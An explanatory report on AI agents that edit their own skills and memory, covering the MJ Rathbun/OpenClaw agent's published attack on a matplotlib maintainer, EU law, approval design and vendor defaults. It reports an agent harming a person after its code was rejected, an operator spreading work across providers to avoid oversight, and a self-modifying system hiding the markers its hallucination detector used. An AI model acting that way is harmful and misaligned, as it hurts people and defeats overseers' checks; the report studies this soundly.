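In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent named MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. According to Willison (2026), the change responded to a request for a minor speed improvement that was labeled suitable for newcomers. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the submission. Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) includes Shambaugh's explanation that the project requires a human who can demonstrate an understanding of any new code. An attack on Shambaugh of about 1,100 words then appeared on the agent's blog.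 The AI Incident Database dates the incident to February 11 and lists the deployer as unknown.

Shambaugh investigated and published the results in a series of posts. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* uses GitHub records to show that the account was active day and night for 59 hours, and that the attack came eight hours in. That pattern suggests a program was operating the account, but a person could still have sent it messages during that time.

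The operator later came forward anonymously. In a statement quoted by The Shamblog, the operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The agent had standing instructions to find and fix bugs in scientific software, respond on GitHub and blog frequently. When it reported a comment, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". After the agent reported the angry reactions, the operator told it to act more professionally, but left it running for six days after the attack. The operator also switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes an apology conditional on the experiment having harmed Shambaugh.

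Nobody has confirmed this account. Shambaugh, the target of the attack, estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published it without direction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. These are personal estimates, although Shambaugh sets out the evidence for each possibility.

The operator also published the agent's SOUL.md, a text file that describes the personality an OpenClaw agent should adopt. OpenClaw's default version includes an invitation for the agent to update the file as it learns. MJ Rathbun's version had at least two authors, and possibly three.

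| Line in the file | Who may have written it |
|---|---|
| "You're not a chatbot." | It also appears in OpenClaw's default template |
| "Your a scientific programming God!" | Probably a person, judging by the spelling mistake and the tone |
| "Don't stand down." | Unknown; the operator can't tell when it came in |
| "Champion Free Speech." | Unknown for the same reason, though the sentence after it misspells "amendment", which suggests a person |

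In a passage of the statement quoted on Hacker News, the operator attributes some of these lines to an unknown "model iteration" and assumes that the files drifted after the agent joined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Shambaugh points out that the operator has a motive to blame drift. The file also included an instruction for the agent to inform its user of any change, but that is no substitute for a version history. Shambaugh had asked for the file's history before the operator came forward, and the operator's statement doesn't establish who wrote the two lines. Shambaugh thinks it most likely that the operator wrote several lines and the agent edited and added others.

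It is also unknown whether any of these lines caused the attack. Shambaugh can easily see how an agent with such a file would write the attack. But the file's "only real rule" was not to be an asshole, and the order to write frequent blog posts came from outside the file. To separate these influences, someone would have to run the agent many times on the same model, with and without the disputed lines, but the operator hasn't said which model it was using.

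A reviewed release would have recorded who accepted the two lines. That record would have helped Shambaugh only if it led to an identifiable person, which is why Shambaugh calls for rules that make agents traceable to their operators. Nguyen and colleagues use the case to illustrate a checklist of 20 conditions that they think make accountability unachievable unless the arrangement itself changes, and they detected 17 of them in OpenClaw. The count comes from only three public sources, one of them Shambaugh's report, so it doesn't show how people usually run OpenClaw. Their more useful observation is that outsiders had nobody else to blame or believe, because the agent was the only actor they could see. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments sided with the agent, mostly in discussions that linked straight to its blog.

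### A field that looks like a signature

Even a product's careful records can mislead readers about who wrote a skill. Hermes stores a field called created_by for skills, which Nous Research describes as "a policy flag, not a provenance claim". The field determines whether the curator, the job that archives unused skills, may act on a skill. When a user hands a skill over to the curator, Hermes sets the field to "agent", even if the user wrote the entire skill.

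Suppose a colleague at the shop writes the refund skill by hand and later hands it over. A manager investigating a wrong refund sees "agent" in the field and blames the software for a sentence the colleague wrote. The manager could just as easily blame a person for the software's changes, because a skill that a person created can contain many lines that the background review added later.

The authorship of some skills cannot be recovered. In the sample status report from Nous Research, 34 of the 112 skills outside the curator's control predate the authorship field, and nothing in their records shows who wrote them. The company therefore refuses to guess. Even thousands of patches by the agent would not prove that it wrote a skill, only that it maintains it.

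The separate ledger of changes is a better guide, but it records only whether the curator, the agent or the user made each change. If six colleagues share an installation, "user" doesn't identify which of them made the change.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, places most of its duties on the provider, which develops a system and offers it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses the system professionally. These are roughly the agent vendor and the organization running the agent. The rules that matter most for self-editing cover only high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first is stand-alone systems in the areas listed in Annex III. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. The second is AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as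 medical devices and machinery.

As of December 2026, the EU AI Act's main high-risk duties do not yet apply. They were due to start in August, but the EU postponed them through an amending act, Regulation 2026/1744 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*), which entered into force on July 27, 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The new dates are December 2, 2027 for systems in the Annex III areas and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS (*Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*).

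The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a provider to assess a high-risk system against the legal requirements before marketing it. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in that assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn in service, it exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. US regulators take a similar approach with change plans for medical devices.

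Suppose an agent ranks job applicants. Its provider documents in advance that the agent may add instructions for reading new résumé formats, as long as its rankings on a fixed set of test cases stay within stated limits. This covers a self-edit for reading a new file type, but not one that ranks people lower for career gaps, which would need a new assessment if it affected compliance. The exemption suits narrow edits that a provider can predict. If an agent may rewrite any of its skills, the provider probably could not describe in advance what it will write. With a release, a person can at least consider whether a change is substantial before it affects an applicant.

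Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help identify a substantial modification. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. OpenClaw's ten saved versions of a skill may not cover six months, but the Act requires logs of events and doesn't explicitly require companies to keep a skill's old text. For systems that keep learning, Article 15 requires developers to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. An agent that writes its own past behavior into a skill could create such a loop.

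According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain these logging and learning rules. Article 43 is in section 5, outside the postponement, but a new assessment has little to check until the requirements in the earlier sections apply.

The refund agent falls outside the high-risk rules, as do most coding agents and personal assistants. Even in an Annex III area, a system that only performs a narrow procedural or preparatory task can be exempt, unless it profiles people. But a self-edit could make an agent high-risk. For example, if customers keep asking to pay in installments, the shop's agent might write itself a skill for judging who can afford to. Annex III lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's purpose so that it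 becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, but the article doesn't address a change of purpose made by the agent itself.

The shop might not notice that anything had changed. Nguyen and colleagues interviewed 27 AI professionals, and 20 coded passages from the interviews mentioned a lack of awareness of accountability standards or of contact with them. The academic papers they reviewed didn't mention this problem.

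### Who pays when a product learns after sale

The EU Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. Member states have until that date to write it into national law. The directive treats software as a product. An injured person has to prove that a defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

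A court judging whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after sale. Under one of the directive's recitals, which guide its interpretation, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior remains liable for harm that behavior causes. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it sold the product. Article 11 removes that defense if the defect comes from software, or from a substantial modification, within the manufacturer's control. A vendor would therefore struggle to avoid liability by arguing that its agent wrote a defective skill after the sale, although courts will have to decide whether an edit on a customer's own computer is still within the vendor's control.

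A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control, and then markets it or puts it into service, also counts as a manufacturer. Under another recital, a product that is substantially modified by continuous learning counts as newly supplied at the moment of modification. An agent sold before December 9 could therefore come under the new rules because of what it learned afterwards.

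The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss. If an agent rewrote its backup skill and then deleted a family's photos, the family might have a claim. A customer who received too small a refund would have to rely on contract or consumer law. The directive also doesn't cover damage to reputation, such as Shambaugh's, or free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

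Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If it doesn't comply, they must presume that the product is defective, though the manufacturer can rebut that presumption. For a vendor whose agents edit themselves, the stamped traces and saved versions described earlier may be the best evidence of what the product was doing.

### What an approval is worth

Requiring a person to approve every edit puts a name in the log, but that person may be unable to predict what the edit will do. Suppose a shop's agent proposes an instruction to check each refund against what the customer paid, and an employee approves it. The next day, the agent refunds 60 euros for a 20-euro shirt because it compared the refund with the total for the whole order. The employee saw one plausible sentence and had no way of knowing that the agent would apply it that way.

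If the shop blames the colleague, approval has only moved the blame to the person with the least information. Nguyen and colleagues use the term "nominal responsibility" for cases where someone is formally responsible for a decision but has no real authority over it. They have little direct evidence for this, only three coded passages from the literature and three from interviews. But the idea is older than their work. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, much as part of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

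Approval still has value, even though the objection is right about signatures given without understanding. The shop can ask the colleague what the request showed and how much time there was to read it. If the request showed only a one-line summary and the colleague had ten seconds to read it, responsibility passes to the manager who designed the approval step. Without an approver, the shop would have to start that inquiry from a setting instead of a person it can question. An approver who expects such questions also has a reason to demand better evidence before accepting the next edit.

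The colleague should answer for the edit itself only if they could see what it would do, knew enough about the payment system to judge it, and were free to refuse it even if refunds kept failing. The AI Act sets a similar standard for the people who oversee high-risk systems. Deployers must choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and the system's design must help them stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output. These duties apply to overseeing the system's operation, not to approving edits, but an approver needs the same things.

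Approval also does little if the approver has no stake in the result. MJ Rathbun's operator could have approved the attack with one word and stayed anonymous. Matplotlib's rule is stricter because it requires a person who can show they understand the change.

The shop could borrow that rule by asking approvers to predict what an edit will do before they see the test results. For the line about refund amounts, the colleague approving it might have to enter on the form how much a customer should get back for returning one of three 20-euro shirts. The colleague would enter 20 euros, the replay in the test payment system would show 60, and the mismatch would block the edit.

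## How current agent products choose

An approver can question an edit in advance only if the agent waits for approval, which usually depends on a default setting. Vendors choose different defaults, and some have changed theirs. In about three months, OpenClaw, the personal agent behind the matplotlib incident, went from holding every self-written skill for review to applying edits immediately.

### OpenClaw's move from review to undo

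OpenClaw's agent keeps the skills it writes in Skill Workshop, which in May 2026 was still an experimental plugin that users had to switch on. OpenClaw's document *Skill workshop plugin* recommended holding every edit for approval at first. It advised against automatic edits if a broad team shares the skills, the workspace contains sensitive procedures, or the agent often handles hostile emails and web pages.

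OpenClaw built Skill Workshop into the main product at the end of May. Under the rules in OpenClaw's June documentation, the agent could write only a proposal, which it stored in a separate file and did not load as a skill. By default, it wrote proposals only when the user asked, and it asked for the user's approval before applying one. Each proposed update included a hash of the skill it would change. If someone edited the skill before the agent applied the update, the hashes no longer matched, so the proposal became stale and could not overwrite the newer text.

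OpenClaw explained this caution in a June blog post, saying that a user can ignore one bad answer, but a bad skill can cause the same mistake in later work.

OpenClaw changed its default in version 2026.8.1 to let the agent create and update its skills without asking. According to the release notes, *v2026.8.1*, this applies to new installations and those with no saved choice, while upgrades keep the user's earlier choice. The notes also list the removal of "redundant" approval prompts, but don't explain either change. Rudolph (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally*, announced the version on August 30 as by far the project's largest update, with more than 16,000 pull requests.

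The same release limited what automatic learning could change. The agent could rewrite skills that came from the Workshop but could only suggest improvements to skills the user had written. Hermes Agent's background review, by contrast, can rewrite skills that a person wrote by hand.

According to an independent guide to OpenClaw, the background review in version 2026.10.4, the stable release in mid-October, edited skill files directly and saved no snapshot that a user could restore. A user who wanted to approve every edit had to change two settings. One made the review write proposals, and the other stopped the agent from applying its own proposals without asking. If the user changed only the first, the agent could still apply its proposals without approval.

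Version 2026.10.10-beta.1, from October 15, removed proposals. Every learned change now took effect immediately, and the agent kept the previous version so the user could undo the change. The guide attributes the removal to pull requests 161057 and 168577 but gives no reason. For users who had chosen review, the repair command that converted their settings turned off automatic learning and archived their waiting proposals. This was the cautious choice, but a user who didn't check the setting could go weeks without noticing that the agent no longer saved lessons.

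By late November, review was available again. According to OpenClaw's current documentation, automatic editing is still the default, but a user can have background reviews save drafts instead. The user can compare each draft with the live skill, then apply or discard it. The user can also ask the agent to read all the drafts together, merge related ones and request approval for the result. This comes close to a small batch release, although nothing tests the drafts on held-out tasks.

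| Date in 2026 | Default for edits the agent writes | How a user could review them first | How a user could undo them |
|---|---|---|---|
| May, experimental plugin | Off | Approval was the standard setting after switching the plugin on | – |
| Late June | Proposals on request, with an approval prompt | By default | Recovery data from before each change |
| August 30, version 2026.8.1 | Automatic for new installations | "Propose" mode | Backups from a weekly maintenance job |
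| Mid-October, version 2026.10.4 | Automatic | "Propose" mode plus a second setting | No snapshots of direct edits |
| October 15, version 2026.10.10-beta.1 | Automatic | No longer possible | Undo, using saved versions |
| Late November | Automatic | Drafts | Undo, using the last ten versions |

One plausible motive for dropping proposals is that someone has to read them. OpenClaw currently doesn't notify the user about waiting drafts, and once there are 50, the background review saves nothing new. An agent that wrote one draft each working day would reach that limit in ten weeks if nobody reviewed them, and "propose" mode would then work much like "off". The gate also covers only background reviews, so a change that the user requests in a conversation still takes effect immediately.

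### What an automatic edit has to pass

According to OpenClaw's *Self-learning*, OpenClaw queues a background review after ten rounds of the model's work in a conversation. The review normally starts once the agent has been idle for 30 seconds. A copy of the agent receives the whole conversation and one extra instruction. It can use only the skill tool and may make at most one change.

The instruction allows a change only if the user corrected the agent's method, a method that wasn't obvious worked after some trial and error, or an existing skill contains a wrong, missing or outdated step. It keeps guesses, unresolved failures and details that apply to only one order, date or place out of the skill. Most OpenClaw reviews are expected to change nothing.

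The shop's note about "other" could still pass, because the agent found it by trial and error and it applies to every refund. Before saving the edit, OpenClaw checks the file's form and scans it for secrets and other critical security problems, but it never checks whether the new text improves the agent's work.

OpenClaw treats another kind of edit much more carefully. Once a day, a job called the skill diet shortens one skill whose main text exceeds 12 kilobytes. A model moves rarely needed sections into separate files and tightens the rest. A program then checks that the moved sections are verbatim copies, that every link works and that the main file is at least 20% smaller. A separate model call compares the old and new text rule by rule to find any that the rewrite dropped, weakened or added. The first model can try once to repair any faults. If a second comparison still finds some, OpenClaw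 keeps the old skill.

An edit meant to shorten a skill without changing its rules therefore faces a stricter check than one that adds a rule. This is probably because the checker can compare a shortened skill with the old text but has no such standard for a new lesson. A company could create one, as the shop did when a colleague marked 60 refunds with the right codes, but a general-purpose product can't do this for each of its users.

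Someone has to notice an edit before they can undo it. OpenClaw shows a notice with an undo button on its browser-based control page. It doesn't send notices to chat channels by default, and it never sends them to Slack. If the shop's customers reach the refund agent through a chat app, the staff will learn about a new rule only if they open the control page. The undo button restores the skills to how they were before the review. OpenClaw saves the current copy first, so the user can also reverse the undo.

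### Rules that earn their place in Bugbot

Bugbot, which reviews pull requests and comments on possible bugs for the code-editor company Cursor's users, has used both designs in turn. When it left beta in July 2025, developers had fixed 52% of the bugs it reported by the time they merged the code. The rate had reached 78% when Cursor announced live learning in Zhao's *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*. Zhao attributes the progress up to then exclusively to offline experiments, in which Cursor changed Bugbot, tested whether the rate rose and shipped the change only if it did. The 78% rate, the best-known figure in the announcement, was therefore achieved through tested releases.

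The figure also has limits, since a language model judged whether developers had fixed each bug and the count covers only public repositories. In Cursor's comparison, the next-best product reached 63%, but each product had reviewed a different set of pull requests.

In April 2026, Cursor's *Bugbot Learned Rules and MCP Support* introduced rules that Bugbot derives from feedback while deployed. Bugbot writes candidate rules based on reactions to its comments, developers' replies, and human reviewers' comments about bugs it missed, and it keeps evaluating these rules against new pull requests. A candidate rule affects reviews only after enough evidence supports it, and Bugbot can disable an active rule that draws consistently negative feedback. Neither step requires a person's approval, although users can edit or delete rules.

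This trial period avoids one weakness of Monday's refund edit, which became a rule after a single case. But as Zhao describes it, the feedback mostly measures whether developers found a comment useful. If a team tires of warnings about a rare security flaw and keeps voting them down, Bugbot could learn to stop giving them, and the negative feedback would stop too. The human reviewers' comments can correct this only if a reviewer spots the flaw. GPT-4o's training on users' ratings ran into a similar problem.

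In the forum request *API or Git-based workflow to promote Bugbot learned rules into repository rules*, a user asks Cursor for a mode in which Bugbot submits each learned rule as a pull request, and for another in which no rule becomes active until a person approves it. The user also wants each rule linked to the comments that led to it. The user's team keeps its rules for coding agents in a repository and changes them through pull requests, but Bugbot's learned rules are stored only in Cursor's dashboard. The team therefore has a second set of rules that has no version history and can contradict the first.

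Another user recommends a script that copies the learned rules into the repository every time someone pushes code. That would keep a history of the rules, but a rule could already be active, without approval, when the script copies it. The first user would rather copy the rules into a file of candidates and adopt them through a reviewed pull request. That file would work much like the proposal queue OpenClaw removed.

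### Facts that Copilot checks when it uses them

GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, checks part of its memory just before using it. Its memory holds personal preferences, which apply to one user, and facts about a repository, which it shares with other users of that repository. GitHub stores each repository fact with citations to the code that supports it. Before using a fact, Copilot compares the citations with the current branch and proceeds only if the code still supports the fact.

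Checking a saved fact against the current code when Copilot uses it can catch outdated facts better than a review before saving. A reviewer might correctly approve a note about where a function is, and a programmer could move the function the next day. Copilot would catch the change the next time it used the note. The check also limits the damage from weak sources. GitHub says that Copilot can save facts from pull requests that nobody merged, but those facts have no effect unless the current code supports them.

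The method is better suited to statements about code, which can be checked against the code itself, than to advice. Suppose the shop's agent could cite the provider's documentation for its note that the provider accepts "other". The citation would pass every check because the note is true, but the agent would keep filing broken kettles under the wrong code.

GitHub also limits who can cause a shared change. Copilot creates repository facts only in response to users who have write access to the repository and have turned memory on. A customer writing to the refund agent has no comparable permission, but their message can still end up in a skill. According to GitHub (2026), the permission prompt for storing a memory now shows whether the entry will be a private preference or visible to every contributor. The person approving it therefore knows whom it will reach, which is one of the four things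 a reviewer needs.

According to VS Code's documentation, deleting a shared fact requires administrative access and removes it for everyone in the repository. Asking the agent to forget a cloud memory only downvotes it. An unused entry disappears after 28 days, but successful validation and use can restart the 28-day period. A true but misleading fact that Copilot uses every week could therefore stay indefinitely.

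### Salesforce's plan for business agents

*Toward Self-Improving Agents* describes how Salesforce wants agents to improve on Agentforce, the platform it sells to companies for running agents in customer service and other work. It is a vendor's account of a system still in testing with selected customers, and it gives no measured improvement for Agentforce. Its opening comparison of a team that uses such a system with one that doesn't is an illustration.

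The business first defines success and sets limits, for example on policy violations. An optimization program then looks for failures in the agent's traffic, proposes changes to prompts, tools or workflow, and tries them in simulation. It keeps a change only if the change improves results and breaks no limit. Each successful fix becomes a permanent test for later changes. The model's weights stay the same. Salesforce considers this an advantage because people can inspect, test and undo every change to the text around the model.

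Companies can require human approval at any stage. Salesforce thinks this works well for one or two agents, but that a company with 10 to 100 needs more automation. For example, if each of 100 agents produces two proposals a week and a careful review takes 15 minutes, the reviews take 50 hours a week, more than one person's full-time job. But a shortage of reviewers doesn't make the proposals any safer, and at that scale a bad edit to a shared skill library can affect more customers. A company could also reduce the work by reviewing the 200 proposals in batches, since many would probably concern the same faults.

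Salesforce warns that an agent in such a loop can learn to close cases quickly with unhelpful answers if the score counts closed cases instead of solved ones. It also cites an experiment with Sakana AI's Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that rewrites a coding agent's own structure. Researchers told the system to improve a score for avoiding made-up information, and one version got a perfect score by no longer logging the markers that the detector relied on. Salesforce's remedy is to have other agents check each proposal against different goals and to require several kinds of evidence, often including a person's judgment.

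Salesforce also ranks the possible changes by maturity. It considers changes to what an agent retrieves and remembers to be ready for production. Sending tasks to specialized versions of an agent has good research support but a shorter track record in production, and letting a system rewrite an agent's workflow is still a research topic.

### The products side by side

The table lists the products above along with products from earlier sections. Each date is that of the documentation or announcement. The Warp entry describes the company's published example, not a default setting.

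| Product | Date | What can change | Who writes the edit | Default before it takes effect | Who is affected | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | November 2026 | Skills the agent wrote | The agent | Format check and security scan | Users of that agent | Undo button or saved version |
| Hermes Agent | 2026 | Almost any skill | The agent | No approval or test | Users of that installation | Ledger of changes |
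| Claude chat and Cowork memory | August 2026 | Notes about the user | Claude | On for personal plans, off for Team and Enterprise | The user | Edit or delete the note |
| Copilot preferences | 2026 | One user's preferences | Copilot | On for individual Pro plans | The user | Delete, or let it expire |
| Copilot repository facts | 2026 | Facts about the code | Copilot | Citation check at each use | Users with memory on in that repository | An owner deletes it, or it expires |
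| Bugbot | April 2026 | Rules for code review | Bugbot | Off; once on, a trial against new pull requests | Everyone whose code it reviews there | Automatic disabling, editing or deletion |
| SkillOpt-Sleep | 2026 | A user's skill and memory files | A model in a nightly job | Held-out test, then the user's approval | The user | Backup files |
| Claude's dreaming | Late 2026 | A memory store | A model in a batch job | The developer chooses review or automatic use | Users of agents with that store | Attach the old store |
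| Warp's triage agent | Undated | A skill for one repository | A second agent, weekly | A person merges a pull request | Users of that repository | Restore the old file |
| Agentforce loop | Undated, in testing | Prompts, tools and workflow | An optimization program | Simulation, with human gates where the company wants them | The company's customers | Restore an earlier configuration |

The entry for Claude's chat memory comes from Anthropic (2026). Its default differs by plan, although the feature is the same.

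### What predicts the choice

Four features might predict whether a vendor lets edits take effect before a person reviews them: how many people share the edited text, whether the product can check it automatically, how much harm a mistake can do, and how easily a user can undo the mistake. The first two fit the table best, especially together.

| | Product can check the content automatically | Product has no such check |
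|---|---|---|
| Edit mainly affects one user | SkillOpt-Sleep waits for approval | OpenClaw, Hermes Agent, Claude's chat memory and Copilot preferences don't wait for a review of the text |
| Edit affects many users | Bugbot and Copilot's facts go live once the check succeeds; Agentforce customers choose their gates | Warp waits for approval; dreaming leaves the choice to the developer |

Where they can, vendors check edits to shared text against outside evidence. Bugbot uses developers' reactions, and Copilot uses the code. Warp's triage work depends on judgment, so a person reads the edit. Most products save edits to personal text without checking them. This makes sense for a note about a preferred language, because the person who reads the result can tell whether it is wrong.

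SkillOpt-Sleep is the exception because it waits for approval even though it affects one user and has the strongest test among the personal products. It may wait because its nightly job can rewrite instruction files that the user wrote, or because it began as a research project. One exception among ten entries is enough to rule out a simple law, particularly since Anthropic and GitHub supply two entries each.

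The harm a mistake could do influences the default less than it should. OpenClaw uses the same automatic default for an agent that keeps recipes and one that sends money. The independent guide to OpenClaw tells users to look through the saved skills now and then, particularly if the agent handles email, money or commands on the computer, which leaves users to adjust for the risk themselves. In May, OpenClaw itself advised against automatic edits around hostile input or broadly shared skills, but the default stays the same in those settings.

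In coding products, someone often checks the agent's work, which is another protection that the table doesn't show. If Copilot relies on a misleading fact, it may write bad code, but a programmer can reject the code before merging it. A bad Bugbot rule leads to a missing or useless comment on a pull request that people can also read. These checks are why the vendor can let the instruction go live. The refund agent pays the customer directly, so its instructions need more care than those of a coding agent with the same memory system.

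The products differ little in ease of undo, since all of them offer some way to correct or restore the text. OpenClaw's history is also evidence against treating undo as a precondition for automatic editing. Automatic editing became the default in August, but direct edits still had no snapshots in mid-October. Reliable undo came later and has evidently served as a substitute for approval since then, but it can't reverse a refund or recall an email that the agent has already sent.

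In organizations, someone with authority often has to approve the memory or learning feature, but nobody has to approve the individual edits. Anthropic leaves chat memory off for Team and Enterprise customers. Copilot memory for an organization's users depends on a setting that the organization or enterprise controls, according to GitHub's help page *启用和管理 Copilot 内存* ("Enabling and managing Copilot memory"). An answer in the Cursor forum thread *BugBot's Learned Rules disapeared?* explains that an administrator has to turn on learning for an organization's repositories.

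The shop fits the lower right cell, since many customers share the refund skill and nothing checks the reason code automatically. By the pattern in the table, a person should approve the agent's edits. But if the shop installs Hermes Agent or OpenClaw and keeps the default settings, which suit someone running an agent at home, the edits will still go live without review.

### Defaults and what people run

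Vendors publish little about what happens after they set a default. Zhao gives one of the few figures, reporting that more than 110,000 repositories had enabled Bugbot's learning and that together they had produced more than 44,000 rules. Most of those repositories therefore had no learned rules yet. Even if every rule came from a different repository, about 60% would have had none, and the true share is probably higher because an active project can easily collect several.

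The same is true of a single OpenClaw installation in automatic mode. Background reviews skip scheduled jobs and private sessions, and the agent can't use the skill tool in a sandbox. OpenClaw keeps in memory a count of the rounds of work toward the next review, so restarting the program resets it to zero. An agent that handles short requests and restarts often might rarely review anything.

OpenClaw's repeated changes make it especially hard to tell which modes its users are running. The August upgrade preserved the setting of anyone who had explicitly chosen review, but the October conversion then switched learning off for those users, who can now choose drafts. Someone who installed the program in September has had automatic editing from the start. It's possible that none of these users have looked at the setting since. OpenClaw's documentation gives no figures for how many installations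 use each mode.

In March 2026, GitHub turned memory on by default for individual Copilot subscribers (*Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users*, 2026). Because the setting belongs to the user and not the repository, one contributor's subscription can be enough for Copilot to start storing shared facts about a project, even if neither the contributor nor the owner chose this. The owner can delete those facts or turn memory off for the repository, but only after finding out that the facts are there.

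Anthropic's figures on approvals in Claude Code suggest that people may also move away from a default as they gain experience. Comparable figures for self-edits would include how many people turn approval on, how many read the full text of an edit before accepting it, and how often they later undo one. A vendor could collect most of this from its own logs, but to interpret a low undo rate it would also need to know how many users had seen the notice.
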